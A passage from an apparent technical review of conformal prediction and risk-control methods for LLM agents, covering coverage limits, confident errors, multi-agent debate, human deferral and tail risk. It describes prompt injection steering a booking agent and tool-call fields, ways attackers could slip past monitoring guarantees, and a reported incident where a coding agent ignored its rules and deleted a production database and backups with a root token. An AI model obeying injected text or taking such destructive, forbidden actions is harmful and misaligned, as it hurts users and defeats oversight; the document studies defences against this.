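If α = 10%, B = 1 and swapping one case changes the cap by 1% on average, the limit is 10.9%. This works because a small change in the cap can change the probability of any action only slightly. Prinster and colleagues get this smoothness from how they construct the controlled agent, so they don't have to assume that the losses change smoothly.

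The exact weights take too much computation after several rounds of updates, so Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier agents as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from samples. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

They report three main experiments:

- **Medical questions.** The system removed doubtful claims from answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. The share stayed at or below its target, and the system kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. This tests their extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise and fall, but not the control of an agent's policy.
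- **Choosing training data.** A learner selected records from three datasets to improve its predictions, while an artificial rule made some records forbidden. Conformal policy control kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% target while the predictions improved. In some cases they became more accurate than those of an uncontrolled learner.
- **Designing sequences.** A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid proposals rose above 80%. Limits somewhat above 60% produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

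The last two experiments support the claim that controlling risk can also improve results. But a limit above 60% makes sense only when errors do little harm, and none of the experiments involved an agent that uses tools over many steps.

The method would be hard to apply to such an agent. The developer needs the action probabilities of both agents, and most frontier models don't consistently provide them. The environment must also remain the same. Within a run, the agent's earlier actions change the situations it faces later, so a developer would have to treat the whole run as one action. The likelihood ratio for the run would then be the product of the ratios at each step, and a cap on it would leave the new agent little room to differ from the old one in a long run. The controlled agent also can't take any action that the old one had no chance of taking, because the probability of each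 action is capped at β times its old probability. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing the two agents slightly so that they can take the same actions, but there would still be no past data on the new actions.

### Inputs written by an adversary

Reweighting can't correct for hidden instructions on a travel site if the calibration data contain nothing similar. The likelihood ratio for such an input is infinite, and no past case shows what the agent would do. The model may give the attacker's preferred flight a probability of 99%. The prediction set would then contain only that flight, and the agent would book it without asking.

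If attackers reach a share p of runs and the other runs remain exchangeable with past ones, the total error rate is at most p + (1 − p)α. With α = 10% and attacks in 5% of runs, the bound is 14.5%. But the attacker controls p, and an attack that works once can be repeated on every site the agent visits.

A developer can add simulated attacks to the calibration data. The guarantee then covers new attacks that are exchangeable with the simulated ones, but attackers have an incentive to look for different ones. They can also keep testing and revising an attack on a copy of the agent until it works.

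Online methods give a guarantee against adversaries, even ones who know the agent's future plans. Huang and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies only to averages over time, not to each step. An attacker could let 1,800 bookings succeed and then exploit the next 223 without violating the bound of Gibbs and Candès. The method also needs feedback on its errors, which a successful attacker would try to hide.

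Robust conformal prediction can protect individual cases if an attacker can change the score by only a limited amount. If the right answer's score can rise by at most M, adding M to the threshold preserves coverage, as in the method for physical controllers. For text, M may be close to the whole range of the score, because one inserted sentence could reduce the probability of the right flight from 97% to almost zero. The prediction set would then have to include nearly every flight. An operator therefore also needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's scores, such as limits on the payment amount and other sensitive tool arguments.

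## Confident errors: what coverage says about actions taken without asking

An agent can book the wrong flight without asking, even when nobody is attacking it. This *confident error* happens whenever the agent's prediction set contains only one action and that action is wrong. It is more dangerous than other misses because a person who sees a list of options may notice that the right one is missing. Coverage limits how often prediction sets miss the right action, but it gives a much weaker limit on how often an agent is wrong when it acts without asking.

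### Why 90% coverage allows more than 10% wrong actions

The usual rule, which Ren and colleagues used in KnowNo, is to act if the set holds one action and otherwise ask. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The prediction set misses the right action in at most 10% of cases.
2. If the set holds one action, the agent takes it, so the action is wrong exactly when the set misses.
3. So at most 10% of the actions that the agent takes without asking are wrong.

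The first two statements are true if the past and new cases are exchangeable. The third doesn't follow, because the 10% is a share of all cases and the agent acts alone in only some of them. Conformal prediction doesn't spread the misses evenly between small and large sets.

Suppose that in 1,000 cases the sets miss 100 times, and 400 sets hold a single action. If all 100 misses fall among those 400 sets, 25% of the unaided actions are wrong. If they all fall among the other 600, none of the unaided actions is wrong. Coverage is 90% either way. In general,

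P(wrong | agent acts alone) = P(acts alone and wrong) / P(acts alone) ≤ α / P(acts alone).

With α = 10%, up to 11% of the actions an agent takes alone could be wrong if it acts alone in 90% of cases, and up to 50% if it acts alone in 20%. If it acts alone in 10% of cases or fewer, all of those actions could be wrong. An agent that asks more often may well make fewer errors, but coverage guarantees less about the actions it still takes alone.

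A developer could choose a smaller α. To guarantee that at most 5% of unaided actions are wrong when the agent acts alone in 40% of cases, α would have to be 2%. But a smaller α makes the sets larger, so the agent acts alone less often and α has to shrink again. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead designs the score so that more sets hold exactly one label at the same coverage. If this raised the share of unaided actions from 40% to 60%, the limit on their error rate would fall from 25% to 17%. The actual error rate could still rise, since the additional actions probably come from harder cases.

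When there are only two options, the error rate can be calculated exactly. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, start from the fact that a set with both options can't miss, while an empty set always does. All other misses must fall in the single-option sets, so

P(wrong | one option) = (α − P(empty set)) / P(one option).

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a fare is refundable, with α = 10%. If 2% of its prediction sets are empty and 40% hold one answer, then (10% − 2%) / 40% = 20% of those single answers are wrong. An operator can estimate this rate without knowing any right answers by counting the sets of each size. The estimate is only approximate for split conformal prediction, because the actual miss rate depends on the calibration sample. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers overlooked this formula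 or used different ones. With more than two options, some misses can fall in larger sets, so the formula gives an upper limit.

Large gaps also occur in real data. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of a drug-discovery dataset with a permitted miss rate of 1%. Among the compounds whose prediction set held only the label "active", which are the ones a chemist would choose to test, more than 30% of the sets were wrong. If overall coverage was 99% as intended, these compounds made up at most about 3% of the total.

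### The same gap in accept-or-intervene rules

Opoku and Banahene's accept rule has the same problem, because it limits accepted failures as a share of all runs rather than of accepted runs. If the limit is 5% and the rule accepts 20% of runs, up to 25% of the accepted runs may fail.

Their own results show how far apart the two rates can be. In the "live" test described earlier, the system accepted only 13.6% of the tasks, and 5.5% of all runs were accepted failures. If both figures describe the same runs, about 40% of the accepted runs had failed. In the question-answering test, the system accepted 42% of the runs and 1.0% of all runs were accepted failures, so only 2.4% of the accepted runs had failed. An operator therefore needs the acceptance rate as well as the controlled risk to know how far to trust an accepted run.

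### Why no method can promise coverage for each case

A guarantee for every individual case would solve the problem, because it would also hold for the cases in which the agent acts alone. Statisticians call this *conditional coverage*:

P(the set contains the right answer | x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x.

Ordinary conformal prediction offers only marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

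Without assumptions about the data, conditional coverage is possible only with useless prediction sets. If an agent returns a small set for a conversation that doesn't exactly match any past one, the calibration data can't rule out that the right action is one the set omits. A guarantee for all possible data must hold even in that case. The same argument applies to every candidate at nearly every input, so each candidate must enter the set with probability at least 1 − α. For a 90% guarantee and a list of ten flights, the set would contain at least nine on average, which is no better than random scores would give.

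Barber and colleagues credit the formal result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, who proved it for numerical predictions. In that setting, the prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that doesn't occur repeatedly.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, coverage for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. Any method with marginal coverage of 1 − αδ meets it, by the same division as above. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, overall coverage of 99.5% is enough, since 0.5%/10% = 5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better than this very cautious solution. The difficulty comes from requiring coverage for all possible groups, including ones nobody would think to define.

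### Calibrating for groups chosen in advance

Developers can choose a few groups beforehand and calibrate each one separately. A booking agent could have separate thresholds for domestic flights, international flights and cancellations. Each group needs its own calibration data. If a group makes up 1% of bookings, collecting the usual 1,000 cases takes about 100,000 bookings.

A single threshold for all groups can easily fail some of them. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested such a threshold on question answering. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, the error rate for a group exceeded the limit in 47% of resampled trials.

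For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each group that contains the new case and use the most cautious one. The result is useful only if the family of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. It should be far below δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of past cases and δ is the smallest share of cases a group may hold. Suppose a developer describes each run by 100 numbers and wants coverage for every ball-shaped neighbourhood that holds at least 10% of runs. The VC dimension is then 101, and δn/(ln n)² reaches 101 only with over 140,000 past runs.

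Coverage within groups still doesn't limit the error rate among unaided actions to α. For example, the misses among international bookings could all fall in single-action sets, so the limit for that group would again be α divided by its share of unaided actions.

### Coverage for the cases that were selected

Jin and Ren address this problem directly. They ask for coverage among the cases that some rule selects, such as "the prediction set holds one action":

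P(the set contains the right answer | case selected) ≥ 1 − α.

The JOMI method first applies the selection rule. If the rule selects a new case, JOMI finds the past cases that the rule would also have selected in its place. These form a reference set, and JOMI calculates a new threshold from their scores alone. The guarantee is exact because, given that the rule selected the new case, that case is exchangeable with those in the reference set. Almost any selection rule works, as long as the order of the past cases doesn't affect it. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues presents a similar adjustment for full conformal prediction.

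The drawback is a smaller calibration set. If the rule selects 40% of cases, 1,000 past cases yield about 400 for calibration. If it selects 2%, only about 20 remain, and the new threshold depends heavily on a few scores.

JOMI also returns a new prediction set, which may hold several actions even though the original held one. If the agent acts unaided only when the new set holds one action, it makes a second selection that the guarantee doesn't cover. In the example with 400 single-action sets and α = 10%, the new sets miss in at most 40 of those cases on average. If 300 of them still hold a single action, up to 13% of the unaided actions could be wrong, which is much better than 25% but still above 10%.

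Some methods instead control the *false coverage rate*, which is the expected share of selected cases that the prediction sets miss, counted as zero when the rule selects nothing. Jin and Ren show that any ordinary prediction set already controls this rate when there is one new case at a time. The rate is then the share of all cases that are both selected and missed, which accept-or-intervene rules also control.

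### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

A developer who cares only about whether an agent's unaided actions are right can bound the error rate of those actions without prediction sets. The simplest way is to fix the confidence cut-off first and then test the agent on new cases with known answers. If it takes 29 unaided actions without an error, the true error rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 unaided actions without an error, or about 750 cases if the agent acts unaided in 40% of them.

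Choosing the cut-off and guaranteeing the error rate with the same data is harder. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which chooses the cut-off using upper confidence limits like the ones above. The paper's own method is easier to apply, but its guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes reliable only as the calibration set grows.

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee for limited data. They assign a loss of 1 − α to each accepted wrong answer, −α to each accepted right answer and 0 to each rejected answer. With α = 10%, the losses from nine accepted right answers and one accepted wrong answer add up to zero. The expected loss is at most zero exactly when the error rate among accepted answers is at most α.

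This loss can rise and fall as the cut-off becomes more permissive, so the usual proof of conformal risk control doesn't apply. An earlier method, LEC, used the most permissive cut-off that looked acceptable on past data, and Wang, Ye and colleagues construct a counterexample in which it exceeds its target. Small excesses matter more when the agent rarely acts. If the expected loss is β above zero and the agent accepts a share r of cases, its error rate on those cases is α + β/r, where α is the target. For an agent with a 10% target that accepts 20% of cases, an excess of one percentage point raises the error rate to 15%.

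Their solution starts from a cautious cut-off that separate data have shown to be safe, then accepts a limited number of additional cases. Suppose the safe cut-off accepts 40% of cases with an error rate of 4%, against a target of 10%. Even if the developer knew these rates exactly, their formula would let the rule accept at most 26 more of 1,000 calibration cases. On three question-answering datasets, the method accepted usefully more answers than the safe cut-off alone, but few or no more when the safety margin was small. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) presents a related method for controlling losses that vary in degree among the predictions a system uses.

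### When the list of actions is incomplete

All of these guarantees assume that someone can judge whether an action is right. This is usually easy when an agent chooses from a list of flights. It is harder when the agent writes a message or search query, because there is no fixed list of alternatives and several versions may be equally good.

If several actions are acceptable, the agent may ask for help when it doesn't need to. For example, its set may contain both "look up the profile" and "search for flights" when either could come first. Yuan and colleagues require the set to contain every acceptable option, which makes unnecessary requests for help more likely.

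When the agent chooses from a fixed set of tools, the list of candidates is complete as long as one of the tools can do the job. In *Improving Decision-Making in Open-World Agents with Conformal Prediction and Monty Hall*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues build prediction sets over such lists, then ask the model again, showing it only the options in the set. They tested this with Llama 3 and Phi-3 models on multiple-choice questions and tool-use tasks. Accuracy improved by up to 4.6% in relative terms, and a score trained to produce small sets reduced their size by up to 13%. The model can't choose the right option the second time if the set excludes it, so the accuracy of this approach can't exceed its coverage.

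For free text, a system has to generate the candidates itself, usually by sampling the model several times. The right action may then be missing from the list before conformal prediction begins. Suppose this happens in 20% of cases and α is 10%. What the guarantee means depends on how the developer treats those cases:

- **Excluding them.** The guarantee then covers only cases with a complete list. Misses could make up 8% of all cases there, plus the 20% with no right candidate, for a total of 28%. If the agent acts alone in 40% of cases, up to 70% of its unaided actions could be wrong.
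- **Adding the option "none of these".** This option counts as the right answer when the list is incomplete, as in KnowNo. If the agent acts on a wrong candidate in such a case, its set has missed "none of these", so the error counts towards the 10%. At most 25% of the unaided actions can then be wrong.

The second approach gives a much stronger guarantee, but the agent has to ask more often. Neither approach could reach 90% coverage at any threshold, because the right action is on the list in only 80% of cases.

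Someone also has to label which past actions were acceptable. If an automatic judge does the labeling and wrongly labels the agent's action acceptable in 5% of cases, the true rate of confident errors can be five percentage points higher than the guaranteed rate.

### Conformal Social Choice: when agents agree on a wrong answer

Developers often have several models discuss a question and act once they agree. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such agreement is. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B held four-round debates on ten-option questions from eight subjects in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions, and in 24% of those they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including the questions on which they agreed on a wrong answer from the start, they were unanimously wrong on 586 questions, or 14%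 of the test set.

The proposed remedy, Conformal Social Choice, calibrates the group's combined opinion:

1. In each round, every model reads a summary of the others' previous answers and states a probability for each option.
2. The system averages these probabilities, giving each model equal weight.
3. It applies split conformal prediction to the averages, with a separate threshold for each round. The nonconformity score is one minus the average probability.
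4. If the set holds one answer, the system acts. If it holds several, a person receives the list. An empty set triggers a full review.

Averaging the models' probabilities keeps information about uncertainty that a vote discards. If all three models rank the same option first but one gives it a probability of only 50%, the average may be too low for the system to act without asking.

The guarantee is ordinary coverage in any round chosen in advance. As the paper stresses, it doesn't cover the accuracy of single-answer sets. It also doesn't apply if the system stops at the first round that produces a single answer, because the right answer could have dropped out of the set in any round up to that point. With four rounds and α = 5%, the union bound guarantees only an 80% chance that all four sets contain the right answer. Splitting the 5% between the rounds would restore the 95% guarantee but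 make the sets larger.

The experiments used this early stopping. The last column of the table shows the α/P(acts alone) limit that would apply if the 5% miss rate carried over to early stopping. The error rates exclude cases where the prediction set first narrowed to a single answer in the final round.

| Subject | Decided without a person | Wrong among these | Limit from coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
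| Law | 6.2% | 10.0% | 81% |
| Health | 34.2% | 7.0% | 15% |
| Engineering | 52.6% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 98.2% | 5.4% | 5% |

On law questions, the system was much more accurate than coverage alone could guarantee, but its error rate is based on only about 30 questions. When the system instead stopped as soon as the models agreed, 32% of its law answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the system leaving doubtful questions to people, not to any better reasoning about the rest.

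They also checked how well the final-round sets identify cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer. A set flagged an answer as uncertain when it held several answers. This happened for 82% of the 586 unanimous errors, but also for 32% of the 3,434 unanimous correct answers. About 4% of the unflagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers. Results varied widely by subject. In mathematics, the sets flagged only 11% of the unanimous errors. In law, they flagged 98% of the unanimous errors but also 96% of the unanimous correct answers, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

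The abstract of the ICML version of *From Debate to Decision* emphasises that the method introduced only two new wrong single answers, one for every 240 errors it caught. This ratio leaves out the roughly 100 unanimous errors that the method failed to flag, where it would have been as confidently wrong as the models.

Acting only when the average probability was at least 95% worked about as well as conformal prediction. This simple rule flagged 79% of the wrong agreements and 27% of the correct ones. Conformal prediction adds a coverage guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the reviewer, but in law that list contained an average of seven of the ten options.

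### Budgeted act-or-defer

An overlapping team developed a method that estimates how reliable the current answer is from similar past cases. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, use the same three models and four rounds of debate. They summarise each debate by two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. The system then finds the k past debates with the most similar numbers and calculates a lower limit on the chance that its answer is right:

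L = (share of the k answers that were right) − b − √(ln(Tm/δ)/(2k)).

Here b allows for differences between the past debates and the current one. The square root term allows for chance. T is the number of rounds, m is the number of values of k tried, and δ is the permitted probability that the statistical limits fail. The system uses the value of k that gives the highest L. It acts if this L is at least 1 − α. Otherwise, it continues the debate or, after the last round, asks a person.

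The user sets a budget β for the share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. The method divides it as

β = δ + α + ε,

where ε allows for information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers. If the assumptions hold, P(acts and wrong) ≤ β. Among the cases in which the system acts, the error rate is then at most

α + ε + δ/P(acts).

This is a tighter limit than β/P(acts) because only δ is divided by the share of cases in which the system acts. The other two terms already apply to each decision to act.

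Such a local guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it depends on assumptions about the data. Similar debates must have similar chances of success, to within b, and the two-number summary must not overstate the chance of success by more than ε. Wang and colleagues provide checks that can reveal serious violations but can't prove that the assumptions hold.

The method also needs a fairly large budget. In the experiments, δ was 3%, ε was 2% and k was at most 512. Even if all 512 similar answers were right and b were zero, L would be only 92.4%, so the system can never act with a budget below about 12.7%. The results below are averages over ten random splits.

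| Benchmark | Error rate if it always answers | Budget β | Acts | Wrong when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 11.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 6.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 3.6% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 29.7% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues highlight that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the first four benchmarks, but this is mostly a result of how the budgets were chosen. They were tuned on training data so that the method would use at most about 10% of them, and even a system that always answers would have stayed within every budget in the table. On BIG-Bench Hard with a budget of 15%, the method acted in 75% of cases and was right in 99% of those, which is a better sign.

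An ordinary confidence threshold was about as accurate at the same share of unaided answers, with differences of at most 0.4 percentage points on the first four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues argue that their method is better because it turns a declared budget into a decision rule before deployment. In these experiments, though, they had to search for a suitable budget on each benchmark. MuSR and GPQA, with only 756 and 546 questions, were too small for useful guarantees at moderate budgets. On MuSR, the system acted in only two of the ten splits.

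### When the person who is asked makes mistakes

Every act-or-ask rule assumes that asking helps. If the person answers wrongly in a share h of the questions they receive, the overall error rate can be as high as

α + P(asks) × h.

With α = 10%, h = 5% and questions in 60% of cases, the limit is 13%. In a longer run, each question is another chance for a mistake, so three questions with independent 5% error rates can raise the run's failure rate by as much as 14 percentage points. A wrong answer can also take the agent into situations that the calibration data don't cover, and then the argument behind KnowNo's guarantee for whole runs no longer holds.

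People may make more errors than their average rate suggests on the cases an agent hands them, because these are the cases the agent finds difficult, and people may find them difficult too. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) notes that its deferral method implicitly assumes an expert who is better than the model, either on average or on certain kinds of cases. For image classification, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) records which labels each expert tends to confuse and uses these records to choose whom to ask when the prediction set holds several labels. A booking agent could apply the same idea by asking the customer which Friday she means and airline staff about the baggage rule.

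How the agent presents the question also matters. Earlier work had only assumed that people can make good use of prediction sets, and *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) provides experimental evidence that they can. Some systems let the expert choose only from the options in the set. If the right option is missing, even a perfect expert must choose a wrong one, so the agent should always offer "none of these".

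People also tire, and a more cautious agent can tire them more by asking more questions. Suppose a developer lowers α from 10% to 5%, and the agent asks in 80% of cases instead of 60%. If the extra questions raise the person's error rate from 5% to 15%, the limit on the overall error rate rises from 13% to 17%. An operator can detect this by occasionally including questions with known answers and tracking the person's error rate as the number of questions grows.

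## From the rate of errors to the size of the damage

### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, and nobody had. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent misused a root API token, an access key with very broad permissions, and deleted both the data and the backups with a single command. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to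 the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The expected damage from an error depends on how likely the agent is to make it, how much it costs, and how much of the loss can be recovered. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong database in one run out of 1,000, and losing the data costs $50,000. The expected damage is $50 per run if nothing can be recovered, and $2.50 if backups restore 95% of the value. If the database held only test data, the expected damage would be close to zero. Coverage is the same in all three cases, because each deletion counts as one miss.

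At least part of the loss at PocketOS seems to have been reversible. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of Railway, the hosting company, helped restore data. A television production's loss may have been harder to reverse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season and erased months of work.

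### Bounding the average damage

Conformal risk control can bound average damage if all losses lie on a scale with a known maximum B. Its rule adds one imaginary loss of size B to the past losses and requires the resulting average to be at most α. If the past losses at the chosen threshold add up to S, the number of past runs must therefore be at least

n ≥ (S + B)/α − 1.

Let B = 1 stand for a full loss of $50,000, and suppose the operator tolerates an average loss of 1/10,000 of that, or $5 per run. The developer then needs at least 9,999 past runs without any loss. If one of the runs had a full loss, the minimum rises to 19,999. The developer could instead choose a stricter threshold, at which the agent would have asked a person before causing that loss, and 9,999 runs would then be enough.

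Over a million runs, this bound allows 100 full losses on average, or $5 million. The actual number could be higher, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. For a threshold fixed in advance, 9,999 runs without a loss show with 95% confidence only that full losses occur in fewer than 3 runs out of 10,000. The developer would need 29,956 runs without a loss to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

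The required number of runs grows in proportion to B, the worst possible loss. If B is $5 million instead of $50,000, keeping the bound on the average loss at $5 per run requires 999,999 past runs. A developer could keep B at $50,000 by recording every larger loss as $50,000, but the bound would then cover only the first $50,000 of each loss. The rule can't be applied if nobody can name a maximum loss.

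The guarantee also requires that more caution never increase the loss, but with real damage it sometimes does. Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new server. Under a lenient threshold, it finishes without trouble. Under a medium one, it stops halfway to ask a question, and customers see errors until someone answers, for a loss of 0.3. Under the strictest one, a person does the whole job and nothing goes wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues restore the condition by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This run then counts as a loss of 0.3 under the lenient threshold too, although the agent would have caused no damage there. The guarantee holds again, but the method becomes too cautious if such cases are common.

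A less cautious repair applies the same correction to the average loss instead of to each run. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the resulting curve is never higher than the one obtained by correcting each run. However, this version compares the curve with α without the reserve for the next loss, and its guarantee holds only asymptotically.

### What averages hide

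Two agents can have the same average loss but pose very different risks. In the table, agent A loses $5 in every run, while agent B loses $50,000 in one run out of 10,000 and nothing in the others.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $5 | $5 |
| 99.9% quantile | $5 | $0 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of runs | $5 | $5,000 |

A company with $40,000 in reserves can easily afford agent A, but a single bad run by agent B would bankrupt it. The 99.9% quantile, also called the *value at risk*, is the loss that 99.9% of runs don't exceed. B's losses are too rare to affect this quantile, so B looks harmless. The average loss in the worst runs, called the *conditional value at risk*, shows the difference between the agents.

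A bound on the average implies a loose bound on the tail. If losses can't be negative, the average of the worst 0.1% is at most 1,000 times the overall average, or $5,000 here. Agent B reaches this limit, but agent A stays far below it. To show that an agent is more like A, a developer has to bound the tail directly.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* and tested it on toxic text. For each prompt, a language model writes a varied set of responses and an automatic scorer rates them. The method keeps the responses that score below a cut-off and defines the loss as the worst human rating among them, so the loss never falls as the cut-off rises. It then uses past prompts with human ratings to find the highest cut-off for which an upper confidence limit on the tail average stays within the target. For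 a new prompt, the system samples responses until one scores below that cut-off. An agent could screen proposed actions this way before carrying one out.

The tests used an older model, Llama 2 7B, and 10,000 prompts, 60% of them for calibration. On the remaining prompts, the tail average stayed within its target for tails ranging from the worst half of cases to the worst tenth. However, the "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the automatic scorer was a deliberately biased version of the same classifier. The less the two agreed, the more responses the system had to sample before one passed.

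Tail bounds require a lot of data because only the worst cases inform them. The main guarantee in Chen and colleagues' paper is asymptotic. They also give two versions that hold for any number of cases but are more cautious. The simpler one has to assume the worst possible loss for a share of cases equal to

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 6,000 cases and 95% confidence, this share is 1.8%, so the method can say something about the worst 10% of cases but nothing about the worst 1%. For the worst 1%, it needs at least 18,445 cases, and for the worst 0.1% more than 1.8 million. The other version is less wasteful in the extreme tail. A bound on a quantile is much cheaper, since it works like coverage and requires only 999 past runs at 99.9%, but it doesn't limit the losses beyond the quantile.

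### Choosing an action for the worst plausible case

An agent can also take the size of losses into account when it chooses an action. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, assign a utility u(a, y) to each action a and each possible truth y. They look for a policy a(x) and a guaranteed utility ν(x) such that

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

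with ν as high as possible on average. This is a value-at-risk goal, because it concerns what the agent achieves in all but a share α of cases.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that an agent that knows only a prediction set should pick the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. They also prove that the best policy for this goal always takes this form if the sets are designed for that goal. Calibrated probabilities play the same role for an agent that wants the highest average utility. Such an agent should act as if the probabilities were correct.

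Part of their utility table for chest X-rays shows how the two approaches differ:

| True condition | No action | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of having COVID-19. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility, at 9, compared with 4.4 for more tests. But if the prediction set contains both conditions, the worst-case utilities of the three possible actions are 0, 2 and 4. The cautious rule picks the action with the best worst-case utility, so it orders more tests.

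In the experiment, the rule based on expected utility chose no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 patients. Risk-Averse Calibration, the method by Kiyani and colleagues, reduced this to below 10% at α = 2%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. For films, it made 75% fewer bad recommendations at α = 5%, but average utility fell by 15%.

Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this method decides how likely each prediction set should be to contain the truth. It lowers that probability when including one more unlikely condition would force a much worse action, so misses tend to fall in those cases. The guarantee is also marginal, so it doesn't limit how often a particular action, such as sending a patient home, turns out badly. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each action to future work.

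A rule based on value at risk can even be less cautious than one based on averages. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the storage an agent wants to delete also holds production data worth $50,000. With α = 2%, the prediction set may leave this possibility out, and the agent would then delete the storage without asking. An agent that compared expected costs would ask a person first, because deleting has an expected loss of $500 and asking might cost $2. Ignoring everything beyond a quantile is therefore dangerous when a rare outcome is extremely bad, however the rule treats the remaining outcomes.

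### Separate limits for the fields of a tool call

Damage often depends on one part of an action. In a payment call, a wrong word in the message to the recipient is usually harmless, but a wrong account number can send the whole payment to a thief. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) therefore set a separate limit for each kind of field in an action, or "role". The roles include targets (such as recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content.

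In the attacks studied, text from an email or website changes a field against the user's wishes. A single limit on the share of wrongly changed fields can be met even when such attacks cause many errors in one role, such as the target. If a role makes up a share p of all fields and the overall limit is α, up to α/p of the fields in that role may be wrong. Targets made up about 12% of fields in the experiments, so an overall limit of 1% could allow about 8% of targets to be wrong. To guarantee at most 1% for targets, the overall limit would have to be α × p, or 0.12%.

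Any method that uses only the overall loss has this problem. Suppose two situations have the same scores and the same number of wrong fields, but the errors are all in message texts in one and all in account numbers in the other. The method has to behave identically in both, so it must be strict enough for the dangerous errors in account numbers even when the only errors are harmless ones in message texts.

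Rahman and colleagues instead apply conformal risk control to each role separately. Each field gets a score for how much more it resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. The method sets each role's threshold with the same rule as ToolChain-CRC, but applies the rule to wrongly changed fields instead of failed runs. If a field's score exceeds the threshold, the system restores a trusted value, blocks the call or asks a person.

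Rare roles remain a problem, because a limit of 1% requires at least 99 past fields. Each model had between 145 and 531 target fields for calibration but at most 22 credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled guarantee doesn't apply to credentials alone. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit for the pool would allow up to 20% of them to be wrong.

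The experiments replayed recorded runs by six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Newer models have since replaced these six models. The table shows averages over all six.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are blocked | Tasks completed if trusted values are restored | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
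|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Separate limits | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

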